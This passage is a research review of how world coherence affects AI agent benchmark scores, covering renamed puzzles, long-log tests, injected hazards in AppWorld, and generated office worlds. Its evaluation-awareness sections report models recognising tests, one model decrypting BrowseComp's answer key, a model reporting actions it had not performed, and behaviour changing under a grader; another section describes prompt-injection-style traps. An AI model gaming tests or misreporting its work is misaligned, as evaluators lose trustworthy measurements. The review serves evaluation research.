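A model might still recognise a famous puzzle under its new names. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised the puzzles in four of the eight areas, including Sokoban, and never did in the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group after the renaming, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised areas and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its strong results, the drop should have been much larger in the areas it didn't recognise.

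The model wrote substantially more reasoning for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Familiar names therefore shorten the model's reasoning even when they make little difference to success, and a tighter limit on reasoning would probably widen the gap in success.

These results could understate how much familiar meaning helps an agent that has to explore. The prompt contained every rule and the full starting position, so the names added no information. In an office, an agent looking for the approval limit can use the title "payments policy" to find the right document. The human players in the video game also had to discover the rules, and the loss of meaning slowed them far more than it now hurts Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning.

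### When the model already knows the facts

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, removed familiar meaning from much longer material. Their test is based on a game of guessing a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the environment lists how the guessed Pokémon compares with the hidden one, such as whether they share a type and which has the higher score for some ability. A program plays the game and produces logs of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The model under test then reads a log and answers questions about it, without having chosen any of the actions.

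In the version without familiar knowledge, codes replace the creatures' names (for example, "Item_84") and their attributes, but the logic of the game stays the same. In the hardest type of question, the model has to combine all the evidence in the log to identify the hidden item. With the Pokémon names, GPT-4.1 got roughly 30–40% of these questions right on the shorter logs. With codes, nearly all the models scored close to zero.

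Fang and colleagues suggest that models relied on remembered associations between Pokémon and their attributes instead of doing some of the reasoning. A model that already knows a Pokémon's type can narrow down the answer even if it has misread part of the log, because it remembers some of the same information that the log contains.

An agent in a private company would have less help of this kind. No model has memorised Harlow Print's bank account, so the agent would have to find it in the records, whether a person or a program wrote them. But the agent would still know what a bank account is, and the coded version of the game removes that sort of knowledge too. An agent's ability to reason about a real office is probably somewhere between the two scores.

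The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and the planning results are a reason to check newer models before relying on the size of the gap. Because almost every model scored near zero, the test also cannot show which came closest to succeeding.

The same experiment gives an idea of how much accuracy drops when evidence is spread out. For each question, Fang and colleagues estimated how much of the log a model had to go through to find and assemble the evidence. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy for four groups of questions, all on logs of 128,000 tokens.

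| Text to go through for the evidence (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 536 | 68.2% |
| 2,044 | 47.3% |
| 3,041 | 36.0% |
| 11,440 | 25.3% |

The four groups differ in their kinds of questions and logs as well as in the amount of text, but the pattern still fits the idea of lost demands.

### Coherent text that hides a fact

In *Context Rot*, a report for the company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on finding a single fact in a long text. In one example, the model had to say what writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the researchers had inserted a sentence with the answer into a collection of essays. They ran the test with the essays intact and again with the sentences shuffled, which kept the topic and the words but destroyed the flow of the argument.

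All 18 models did better, on average, with the shuffled text. The researchers varied the length of the text and the position of the fact, and used both essays and scientific papers. They published the size of the effect only in a chart, which shows its direction more clearly than its size. The result surprised them because an unrelated sentence ought to stand out more in a well-ordered essay, and they have no definite explanation.

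Shuffling removes something close to the second strand of coherence, because sentences no longer follow from the ones before them. If the same thing happened in agent tasks, agents would score too high in environments without a story, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

But the inserted fact was unrelated to the essays in both versions, so nothing in an essay could lead the model to it. In version C of the Harlow Print task, by contrast, one record can lead the agent to another. The experiment therefore measures how much coherent text can hinder the search for a fact, but not how much it can help when the fact belongs to the text. Finding one sentence is also much simpler than planning, because the model makes no decisions that affect later ones.

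Chroma benefits if customers distrust long inputs, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. That is a good reason to want independent replications of its general finding that performance falls as inputs get longer. The shuffling result is less suspect because it doesn't obviously help Chroma sell its software.

No one seems to have published a replication of the shuffling result on newer models. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) ran a fairly similar test on 12 models, using texts made of many documents, but it compared documents ranked by relevance with documents in random order and did not shuffle the sentences within each document. It reports that all the models got significantly worse as the text grew to 128,000 tokens.

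Two other experiments by Hong and colleagues are more relevant to agents. In one, they added sentences that resembled the right answer, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. A coherent office contains many similar distractions, such as last month's invoice from the same supplier or the supplier's old bank account, and these are much harder to dismiss than a newsletter or a chat about football.

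In the other experiment, they asked models 306 questions about a user's chat history. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the relevant parts only about 300. Every model did significantly better with the relevant parts alone. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates it needed, although they were there. A generated task that supplies only the necessary records is like the short version, so it would miss this kind of failure.

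### The same task in a less helpful world

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, changed the surroundings of real agent tasks. They started with AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, and selected 618 tasks in which the agent has to change something. For each task they kept the instruction, the correct result and the verifier, and added up to four hazards to the world:

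- Another person asks for a change that only the user should be able to authorise.
- Text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated to the task.
- A message suggests making a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An app reports an error without saying whether the agent's last action took effect.

In one task, the user wants the agent to change the password for the payment app Venmo to one the user has chosen. In the altered world, a contact called Michael emails to say that the password is too short and suggests another.

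With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The request from another person did the most damage on average, causing agents to fail 42% of the tasks they had previously passed. Of the 13 models that had four tries at each task, 12 did worse in the altered world, even counting only their best try, than with a single try in the original one.

The strongest models lost the most points, but not the largest share of their original scores. Claude Fable 5.1 fell about 41 points, from 96.6% to 56.0%, and kept 58% of its original score, while the average model kept 45%.

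This is strong evidence that an agent's score in a tidy, isolated world can greatly overstate how well it would do in a world where other people's messages bear on the task. Lia and Dipta call the score in the original world a ceiling on real-world performance. But the 38-point drop isn't an estimate of what happens in an ordinary office, because few real tasks come with four traps, and for most of the scenarios the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages so that it would come across the traps. The original version included that sentence too, so it doesn't explain the drop.

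The word "ceiling" is also accurate only if the rest of the world can only make the task harder. None of the added messages helps the agent. An agent that ignored everyone except the user would avoid Michael's trap, but it would fail version C of the Harlow Print task, where a colleague's message about the supplier's new bank is true. If a test contains only traps or only useful clues, an agent can do well by distrusting every message or trusting every message, but in an office it has to work out which ones to believe.

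The 2023 benchmark CompWoB changed the links between tasks by joining simple web tasks into longer ones. Agents' success on the single tasks did not carry over to the combinations. Some loss is unavoidable because the agent has to succeed at every task in a combination. Any further loss would have another cause, such as longer instructions or the need to keep two goals in mind. The result is mainly of historical interest, since agents have improved greatly since then.

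None of these experiments isolates the effect of cross-environment clues in long agent tasks. To do that, researchers would have to keep the steps of a task the same and change only whether a fact in one app is useful in another. Scrambling names doesn't change the links, and the shuffled essays have no link to the hidden fact. Lia and Dipta add links between apps, but the agent succeeds by rejecting those links.

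### Can a model tell that the world is fake?

Incoherence could also affect scores indirectly, by making a model suspect that the situation isn't real. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A forecast of snow at 27°C, like the one in CompoWorld's published example, might be enough for a model to recognize a test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates such suspicion when it is caused by the task, such as an unusually high-stakes request, from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. The tests used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Without enough guidance, the model playing the user tended to provide suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses.

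The researchers therefore copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, a real coding agent. After this change, every model they tested was less likely to mention a test unprompted. They also ran ordinary coding tasks in the new environment and asked models to distinguish records of these runs from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could still pick out the scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, presumably because those tasks are unusual in themselves.

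This is good evidence that a more realistic environment makes models less suspicious. It doesn't show how much contradictions matter on their own, because Souly and colleagues changed the tools, the instructions and the style of the responses together.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the simulator draft each new message or tool result, then revise it after a copy of the model under test criticised it for looking artificial. The researchers showed each model a simulated conversation beside a real one and asked which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulated one 10% of the time before the change and 26% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2% to 7%. Models also voiced less suspicion during the tests, though GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with. When asked to compare,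 models could still usually identify the improved simulations.

A model can also recognise a test by its format, however coherent its content. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models could tell tests from ordinary use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, but only 0.508 on prompts in which a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like an exam question. A model like this would suspect that a world laid out like a benchmark was a test even if it was perfectly consistent, and might not recognise a contradictory one as a test if it read like a normal conversation.

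What a model writes is also a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern in the internal activity of each of six open models that distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did. Searches of transcripts can also flag suspicion that isn't there. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to search transcripts for suspicion, and a manual review found that all the cases it had flagged in models other than Claude were wrong or ambiguous.

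### Does suspicion change the score?

Most of the evidence about behaviour concerns safety rather than success. In the more realistic tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, and Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour than in the cruder tests. But the realistic tests also ran longer and contained less open harmful requests, so reduced suspicion may not explain these changes. A model may have missed a problem that was obvious in the cruder version.

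Nayan and colleagues controlled for this by keeping harmful requests the same and adding a sentence about the situation. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% with no added sentence, 13.2% when the sentence mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Since both sentences lowered compliance, the effect may come more from a reminder that the answer matters than from a belief about being tested. Heidari and colleagues also cite papers with mixed results. One reports that voiced awareness inflates measured safety, and another that awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

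In the clearest case of suspicion affecting success, the suspicion helped. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure information on the web. According to a summary of Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred in two runs that it might be in an evaluation, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the encrypted answers. The newsletter Natural20 reports that this happened after hundreds of failed attempts, when the model concluded that the question looked artificial.

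Unintended solutions had little effect on the overall score. Anthropic flagged 11 among the 1,266 problems, most of them from ordinary leaks such as papers and blog posts. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. On newly generated tasks, an agent that became suspicious could not raise its score by finding leaked answers.

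None of these studies measured whether an implausible world makes models try less hard at ordinary tasks or fail more of them. Suspicion might hurt performance by making an agent careless, or help by stopping it from wasting time on a contradiction that the verifier doesn't check.

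## Can a generator build a coherent world before it writes the tasks?

In 2026, several research groups built coherent worlds before the tasks were written, although people still wrote or revised most of the tasks. In world-first generation, a program builds a whole world with a history and then draws tasks from it. CompoWorld instead uses task-first generation, planning one task and then creating only the records that task needs. Dormans's game levels follow the same order, with the mission generated before the rooms. AgentSkiller falls between the two because its tasks share merged databases, but the program creates new records for each cross-domain task.

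For the Harlow Print invoice, a task-first generator would write the invoice, an approval policy and, if the plan called for it, a chat message about a change of bank. A world-first generator would start with an event, Harlow Print changing banks on a certain day. The chat message and the outdated payment record would follow from that event, and several tasks could too, such as paying the next invoice, correcting the record or tracing a payment sent to the old account.

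### A murder before its mystery

An early version of this method, *MuSR* (2023), produced reasoning problems in the form of short stories. Sprague, Ye and colleagues had a program choose the murderer before a language model wrote the story. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while an innocent suspect lacks one of the three. The model breaks each element down into a tree of smaller facts, where every conclusion follows from the facts below it and some common knowledge. It then writes the story from the facts at the bottom, without stating the conclusions. For example, a story might mention that a suspect trains horses at the victim's stable, so the reader can work out that she could get into the building.

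This order gives the problem a known answer and the clues a reason to fit together. But each world supports only one question, and the reader cannot change anything in it. In an office, many records have to agree with each other and keep making sense after the agent acts.

### A phone filled one app at a time

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) built such worlds for a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. Each world, called a universe, is the complete contents of one person's phone. One belongs to a retired French physics professor and another to a Chinese professional athlete. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the synthetic content, according to *ARE* (2025), Meta's description of the underlying platform.

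The program starts with short descriptions of people from a public collection. It expands them to suit the universe's location, turns them into contacts and picks one person as the phone's owner. It fills the Contacts app first, and each other app after the ones whose data it needs. Before writing emails, the program retrieves the contact list so that the people in the emails are on it. It checks the people in calendar events against the same list, and matches past taxi rides to the places where the owner spends time. If two apps conflict, the more basic one takes precedence.

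The calendar comes closest to a history of the owner. The model writes a week of events, summarises it and uses the summary to write the next week, and it can repeat this to cover months. Other apps have less to do with the owner. The shopping app contains 500 products from a public Amazon dataset, and every universe has the same files.

These checks keep names and places consistent, but Froger and colleagues list three kinds of link that they do not handle:

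- Message times may not fit the calendar, so a friend could suggest lunch in an hour on a day when the owner is abroad.
- Two people's relationship may change from one channel to another, for example from close in chat to formal in email.
- A message may mention a photo that is not in the file system.

The first of these gaps would affect version C of the Harlow Print task, where the calendar shows why the finance manager does not answer. If a generator does not coordinate messages with the calendar, such a clue appears only by chance, and an agent that relies on the calendar may draw the wrong conclusion.

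Human annotators wrote the 800 core scenarios, which are spread over 10 universes. They explored a universe, wrote a request and specified the changes the agent should make, along with any events that should happen in the meantime. Other annotators then checked the result. In an example from *ARE*, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the user's father. The agent asks the mother in a chat, but she replies by email, so the agent has to notice the answer in a different app. In CompoWorld's product environment, by contrast, nothing happens unless the agent acts.

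Each scenario focuses on one ability, such as searching, adapting to a reply or meeting a deadline. Froger and colleagues also tried artificially combining three or more abilities, but the tasks were unnatural and did not give a clear evaluation signal. They publish no figures on this, and combining abilities is different from combining apps. Their experience is still a reason to be cautious about composed tasks like the seven-visit version of the Harlow Print payment, which is difficult because it requires many connections at once.

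The verifier also limits how much the tasks can resemble ordinary requests. It accepts only one set of changes, so an agent that sends the right message through the Messages app fails if the reference solution used Chats. Annotators therefore had to write requests that left little doubt about what the user wanted. In this respect the scenarios are closer to version B of the invoice task than to version C, even though their world is much larger.

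The best model tested, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, scored 42.1% overall, while an average human annotator could solve every task. These are 2025 models, so the gap is probably much smaller now. Part of the gap came from slow reasoning rather than poor understanding of the world. GPT-5 scored zero on the tasks with deadlines because simulated time kept running while it reasoned, but 34.4% when its reasoning took no simulated time.

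### Where a company's past comes from

A phone's contents can be consistent even if little has happened to its owner, but office work depends on earlier decisions. Environment builders have taken those decisions from real records, computed them from rules, or simulated them with language models.

Hua and Lian based their pharmaceutical company on real records, so its events had real causes. They removed identifying details and stored the result as structured data, from which a program generates the files. To set up a test, they choose a version of the company, a date and an employee's job. The date and the job determine what the agent can see. In their sample world, a quality employee could not see an approval before the day it took effect.

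*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) generates and records a company's past before it writes the company's emails, chats, calendars and documents. A model expands a short description of the business into a fuller profile, and the generator then creates employees, job histories, projects and access rights. It next creates six months of events, such as experiments, payments and reports, and stores them in a temporal graph, a network of facts that records when each one was true. The generator creates events in two passes because some parts of the past depend on each other. For example, it needs wage figures to work out changes in the number of staff, and the ledger can supply those figures only after the first pass.

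*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses models to simulate an organisation's past. A program first turns a description of the organisation into departments, roles and an initial set of files. Models then play the staff, who write to each other, hold meetings, give work to assistant agents and review the results. In one simulated financial-modelling firm, GPT-5.5 played all 12 employees and their assistants. Over 181 simulated days, the number of files at the firm grew from 27 to 497.

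Having simulated employees act out the past creates real causal links, since a revised forecast exists because a reviewer asked for one. But the forecast may still be wrong. *OrgForge* found that documents written in sequence agreed better with each other but could still depart from the underlying facts, and the same could happen when one simulated employee builds on another's mistake. Chen and colleagues' numbers are more reliable because code computes them, but their company contains only the kinds of event they programmed.

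However, a situation can be coherent without a long shared history. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tests agents on 100 separate workdays, each in a small organisation. The researchers chose what to test, and coding agents then wrote the tasks and their worlds. This is closer to task-first generation, but the worlds contain much more than linked records. Across them, a language model plays 482 colleagues, each with their own role, authority and goals. A colleague may refuse a request the agent emails, ask a question about it or misunderstand it.

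People can also build the world by hand before writing the tasks. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts create a project's files and tools and then write several tasks about it. Hua and Lian consider this the closest design to their own, but point out that all the tasks use the same materials and are not set on a particular date or limited to what one employee can see. Experts can draw on their own experience to make a project realistic, but each new world takes more of their time.

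### From history to task

AutoBuddy-Bench, the benchmark in *AutoBuddy*, derives its tasks from events that require an employee to act, and computes the right outcome from the company's records and rules. In one example, an engineer has to choose which model to promote from three training runs. Run B has the lowest error, but it used more data than the others, and the lab allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. The right choice is therefore run A, the best of the comparable runs. Nobody gives the agent the task directly, so it has to find both the request and the rule.

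Hua and Lian's two experts instead wrote eight tasks about events that had actually happened and based the grading criteria on the outcomes. For OfficeTown, researchers took requests from simulated employees, kept the files those employees had at the time, and removed later solutions. They edited each request to stand alone, and 71 experts commented on the tasks and criteria during development. The finished tasks have a median of 37 input files, compared with nine in Hua and Lian's expert-picked sets. The tasks also share files. The 6,951 different files appear 18,082 times in total, so each is used in 2.6 tasks on average.

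When tasks share a history, agents can make mistakes that isolated tasks don't allow. In AutoBuddy-Bench, the agent first has to list what its employee still needs to do. Across 51 runs, agents wrongly listed 1,663 items. About 60% were requests that someone had already answered on an earlier day, and 28% were requests to a colleague. If a generator creates only one request and its supporting records, there are no old requests for an agent to list by mistake.

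However, a test can include a demand like this without counting it in the main score. Of the finished requests that Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88% as unfinished, yet it came fourth of 17 models in AutoBuddy-Bench's end-to-end ranking, because redundant work doesn't lower a model's score on the graded tasks. In a real office, such work might mean that customers receive the same invoice twice.

CoworkerBench penalises unwanted actions. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to reschedule a local show that an advertiser was counting on. The agent must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. It could have learnt this from the advertiser's contract in its files. GPT-6.2 Astra handled the schedule well but made an unapproved offer in two of its three attempts. In one of those two, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the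 email had already gone out.

Barres and colleagues separate technical checks, which an agent can pass alone with what it has been given, from organisational checks, which depend on its relationship to other people. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. On tasks with both kinds, 79% of the strongest agents' failed runs passed every technical check, so a test without the organisational checks would have counted those runs as successes. This is good evidence that leaving out the people around a task can inflate an agent's score.

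### Checking a world that many tasks share

Builders check different things, and not all of their checks concern coherence. Hua and Lian rebuilt their company three times and confirmed that the files were identical. They also planted four errors, such as a changed file and a deleted source, and their checks caught all four. Two reviewers then judged whether an employee could see enough evidence to meet each of the 72 grading criteria, and this review uncovered one real gap. These are strong checks that every agent gets the same fair test. To keep the records consistent with each other, Hua and Lian could rely mainly on the fact that a real company had produced them.

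Chen and colleagues had to create that agreement. Their generator ties every document in a task to an exact version and to the data behind it, and rejects the world if any tie is missing. An automatic check also confirms that each request mentions what its answer depends on, such as the recipients.

Two tasks can each be valid but make an odd situation together. In AutoBuddy-Bench, one employee received two requests from the same colleague on the same day. By email, the colleague asked for every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more to be sent, whatever its due date. In a chat message, the colleague asked for unsent invoices that were already past their due date to be sent. GPT-6 Luna asked which rule applied, sent nothing and scored zero on both tasks.

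An agent could have followed both requests, since neither forbids what the other asks for. But a careful bookkeeper might ask whether the second message was meant to replace the first. Chen and colleagues report that agents stopped to ask, or reported that they were blocked, in 28.9% of their attempts at business-system tasks, often because of pairs like this. They count these as the agents' failures. At least some may instead result from flaws in the generated world. If so, the benchmark underestimates the agents, and checking tasks individually would not reveal why.

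The tasks can also interfere with each other directly, because the agent completes one employee's tasks for a given day in sequence and an earlier task may change records that a later one needs. If the agent fails a business-system task whose records were changed this way, Chen and colleagues exclude that task, which removes up to seven tasks per run.

Barres and colleagues avoid this interference by giving every task its own day. For each task, they made a reference run that passes every check and about seven deliberately wrong runs that must fail the checks written for them. After each test, a program checks whether the scripted events happened as planned and discards the run if they did not. People also judged whether the tasks made sense, and found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews.

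Coding agents produced 3,354 candidate tasks, of which 510 passed an automatic filter. The researchers revised the most promising over at least two weeks and accepted 100. For OfficeTown, experts reviewed 1,051 candidates during construction, and 394 of the final 406 tasks have expert feedback on record. Language models can write office worlds easily, but for both benchmarks people still decided which situations were realistic and what a good answer was.

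### What current agents score

| Benchmark | Worlds | Tasks | Best agent tested | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | 10 | 800, plus 320 variants | GPT-5 | 42.1% |
| WorkWorlds | 1 | 8 | Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% of criteria |
| AutoBuddy-Bench | 1 | 120 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% of credit |
| OfficeTown Bench | 23 | 406 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.4% of tasks |
| CoworkerBench | 100 | 100 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% of tasks |

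These scores do not show whether coherence helps or hurts agents. Two of the benchmarks give partial credit, while the other three give no credit unless an agent passes everything that is graded. Barres and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, which removes easy tasks and lowers scores.

The score also depends on how reliable an agent has to be. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 84% of the CoworkerBench tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50% in all three. A company that lets an agent send emails to customers should care more about the second figure, because it cannot have the agent do the work three times and keep only the best result.

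Even the ranking of agents changes from one coherent world to another. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Grok 4.7 by 70% to 64% on AutoBuddy-Bench and by 47% to 26% on CoworkerBench, where both models ran at their highest tested effort. On OfficeTown Bench, Grok 4.7 won by 58% to 51%. A generated test's ranking of these two models could therefore match the ranking from one coherent world but not another.

People also struggle in an unfamiliar organisation. Barres and colleagues had professionals take the agent's place in CoworkerBench. Working alone, the professionals met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed only 6.2% of the workdays. The clock ran eight times faster than real time, so these figures are a low estimate of their ability. Like METR's experiment with outside contractors, the results still suggest that a company's history helps its own employees more than newcomers.

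### Has anyone removed the history?

The most direct test of the underestimation hypothesis would keep the tasks the same and replace the shared history with unrelated records. None of these projects' main experiments does this. Wei and colleagues say they will study the effect of persistent history in future work.

Their training results do not fill this gap. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 9.4% to 19.4% on APEX-Agents after training on OfficeTown's data, so work in simulated companies can teach skills useful in worlds built by experts. But much of the gain could have come from imitating stronger models. To show that the history helped, Wei and colleagues would have needed to train another copy of the model on the same amount of isolated office work.

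Hua and Lian's experiment comes closest, because the expert-picked files leave out nearly all of the company's past. Agents scored higher with the picked files, mainly because they found the evidence more often. Hua and Lian estimated that agents would have scored 78.4% in the full company if they had found the evidence just as often there, compared with the 76.9% they actually scored with the picked files. The rest of the company may have helped slightly, but with eight tasks the difference is too small to separate from chance.

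The result was clearly reversed in one task, where the agents had to defend a validation. They met 78.7% of the criteria in the full company but only 65.7% with the picked files. They found the evidence equally often in both settings, but when they had found it, they met 92.9% of the criteria in the full company and 78.6% with the picked files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had probably left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence.

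This task is the clearest example in these projects of the lost help that the hypothesis predicts. But it is only one of eight, and the agents did better on the other seven when they had less of the company to work with. In most of these tasks, having to search through the company's records hurt the agents more than the records helped them.

Choosing files for each task separately also introduces errors. Switching between the two experts' sets for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. One expert's first set lacked an excerpt that all 14 of a task's criteria required. The full company included the excerpt, but Hua and Lian had to add it to the expert's set before the test. A task-first generator could make similar errors whenever it selects the records an agent will need.

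### One deep world or many shallow ones

A deep world can support many linked tasks, but they all describe the same company. Suppose the results of any two tasks from one world have a correlation of ρ, because they share its people, rules and style of writing. By the formula used earlier for variants of a template, n tasks from this world are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a single world can never be worth more than ten independent tasks. AutoBuddy-Bench's 120 tasks would be worth about nine. OfficeTown's 406 would be worth about 150 if its 23 organisations had equal numbers of tasks. The true correlation is unknown, though Wei and colleagues do warn that tasks from the same organisation may be dependent. A developer with only one world can learn a lot about how agents perform in that company but little about the next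 one.

A large number of tasks can also hide repetition within a world. AutoBuddy-Bench's 120 tasks belong to 11 families, and 27 of the tasks involve reviewing a report. A world with a varied history can still produce repetitive tasks, because the program finds only the kinds of task that its rules describe.

Errors spread in a similar way. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 tasks use a supplier's bank record, and each record has a 5% chance of being wrong. If each task has its own world, about one or two tasks will be faulty. If all 30 share one record, there is a 5% chance that all of them are faulty, and otherwise none is. The average number of faulty tasks is the same, but the shared world occasionally spoils 30 tasks at once. However, 30 failures with the same cause are easier to notice than one, and a single correction fixes them all.

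The habits of the model that writes the world may also show up throughout it. Simulated employees might explain their decisions more fully than real people do, or write a note whenever something changes, which would give agents more clues than a real office offers. Agents based on a related model might also find the writing unusually easy to follow. Wei and colleagues caution that language models can encode social and professional biases, and that the organisations they simulated are only examples.

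Barres et al. tested part of this problem by changing the model that played the simulated colleagues. In 30 tasks, the scores of three agents did not change significantly when Kimi K3.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This suggests that scores don't depend much on which model writes the colleagues' live replies. The tasks, files and scripted events stayed the same, so the test does not show how much scores depend on the model that wrote them. Real records avoid most of these habits but cost more. Hua and Lian's study of one company and eight tasks cost about $18,000, including about $13,000 for experts.

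The agent always arrives after the history has happened, which is the most important limitation for long-horizon reasoning. OfficeTown gives it a fresh workspace for every task. AutoBuddy-Bench starts again after one employee's tasks for a day, which is 1.3 tasks on average. In Hua and Lian's company, no one else changes anything while the agent works. The agent may need a month-old chat message, but it can read the message a few minutes before using it. It never has to remember what it promised a supplier last month or deal with the consequences of paying the wrong account.

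## How can a test builder measure the bias in a generator?

A builder can generate each task in several versions that require the same steps but differ in how coherent their worlds are. If agents score lower on the versions that resemble the generator's usual output, tests made with that generator underestimate the agents' ability. Earlier experiments varied coherence alone in planning problems, video games and long texts, but not in the links between apps in a long agent task. A benchmark for coding agents includes a similar comparison, and its weaknesses show what a better study would have to control.

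### Coffee batches and random dogs

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to build a small web service that stores records. It then requests changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record, for up to 100 turns. A program updates a reference specification after every request and writes tests from it. The agent normally gets two more attempts after a failure. Its score is the number of turns it passes before a failure that it can't repair.

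A language model can write the requests as a plausible development story, or a program can pick valid changes at random. One specification written by the language model describes batches of coffee and customers' subscriptions, while a random one describes a dog with fields such as "deleted_shared_unique". Six of the seven models tested showed no significant difference between the two kinds of request, and the seventh scored very low on both. GLM-5 lasted 17 turns longer with the random requests, but with only 20 scenarios this could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

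The two kinds of request also differ in their logic. In the published examples, every field in the coffee specification must reject empty values, while every field in the dog specification accepts them. Agents often wrongly accepted empty values, so the random version may have been easier for a reason unrelated to coherence.

Familiar content can also mislead an agent. One agent had to store an activity type as free text, but decided that only "walk", "play", "feed" and "groom" were valid, and kept this rule through all 11 attempts the researchers allowed in that run. An agent would be less likely to invent a rule for "deleted_shared_unique", so a study of coherence has to be able to detect whether coherence harms agents as well as whether it helps them.

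### Sixteen versions of one task

To avoid such differences in logic, the builder can keep the dependency graph, the length of the reference solution, the tools, the step budget and the verifier the same. The builder then varies four features of the world separately. For the Harlow Print invoice, the clue could be the supplier's change of bank:

| Feature | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
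| Meaning | "Entity 12 has a new value in field 7" | "Harlow Print has changed banks" |
| Location of the clue | A note in the payment system | A message in the chat |
| Repetition | The clue appears once | An email also mentions the change |
| Irrelevant links | Other messages are about football | Another supplier, Harlow Paper, has also changed banks |

Two settings for each of four features give 2⁴ = 16 versions. Testing all of them is called a factorial design, and its main advantage is that every run contributes to all four comparisons. For example, the builder can compare the eight versions that repeat the clue with the eight that don't. The design also shows interactions between features, such as a second copy of the clue that helps only when other messages are misleading. A builder who can't run all 16 versions can run a balanced set of eight, which still measures the average effect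 of each feature but can't separate all the interactions.

The builder must take care to keep everything else equal. Opening the chat message should take as many tool calls as opening the note, and a second copy of the clue must not create a shorter route. Every version should contain about the same amount of text, because Zhao's results with arithmetic chains suggest that extra text alone can lower accuracy. The builder also has to check each version for faults. Moving a clue can make a task impossible, and the resulting failures would look like an effect of coherence.

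The bias is the score on the versions that resemble the generator's output minus the score on those that resemble a coherent office. A negative result means the generator's score is too low. CompoWorld, for example, uses meaningful names and puts clues in different apps, but it rarely repeats clues or adds misleading links. If repetition would add 8 points to an agent's score, misleading links would remove 12, and the two don't interact, the generator's score would be 4 points too high.

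This result depends on how much repetition and how many misleading links the builder considers realistic. Counting how often facts recur in real records, such as those behind Hua and Lian's rebuilt company, would be better than guessing.

### Controlling length

The builder needs to run these versions at several lengths. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) controls length and misleading options separately. In one of its six subject areas, the agent fills gaps in a course timetable. Each gap has 25 candidates, and only one is right. Some candidates break a rule for that gap, such as a price limit, so the agent can reject them immediately. Decoys satisfy that rule but break one for the whole timetable, such as a limit on the total price. The number of gaps ranges from 1 to 21, and the total number of decoys from 0 to 25.

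When there were no decoys, the number of steps agents took rose roughly in line with the number of gaps. With 15 gaps, scores fell as the researchers added decoys. The program also proves that every decoy is wrong, whether the agent filled the earlier gaps with right answers or decoys. A builder who adds misleading links to an office needs a similar guarantee, for example that Harlow Paper's new account is the wrong one to pay whatever else the agent does.

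More gaps don't always make a task deeper. Without decoys, the agent can fill each gap separately, so a task with 21 gaps is little more than 21 short tasks. Yang and colleagues have only six tasks for each combination of gaps and decoys, one per subject area. That is too few to measure any one combination precisely, although the overall pattern is clear.

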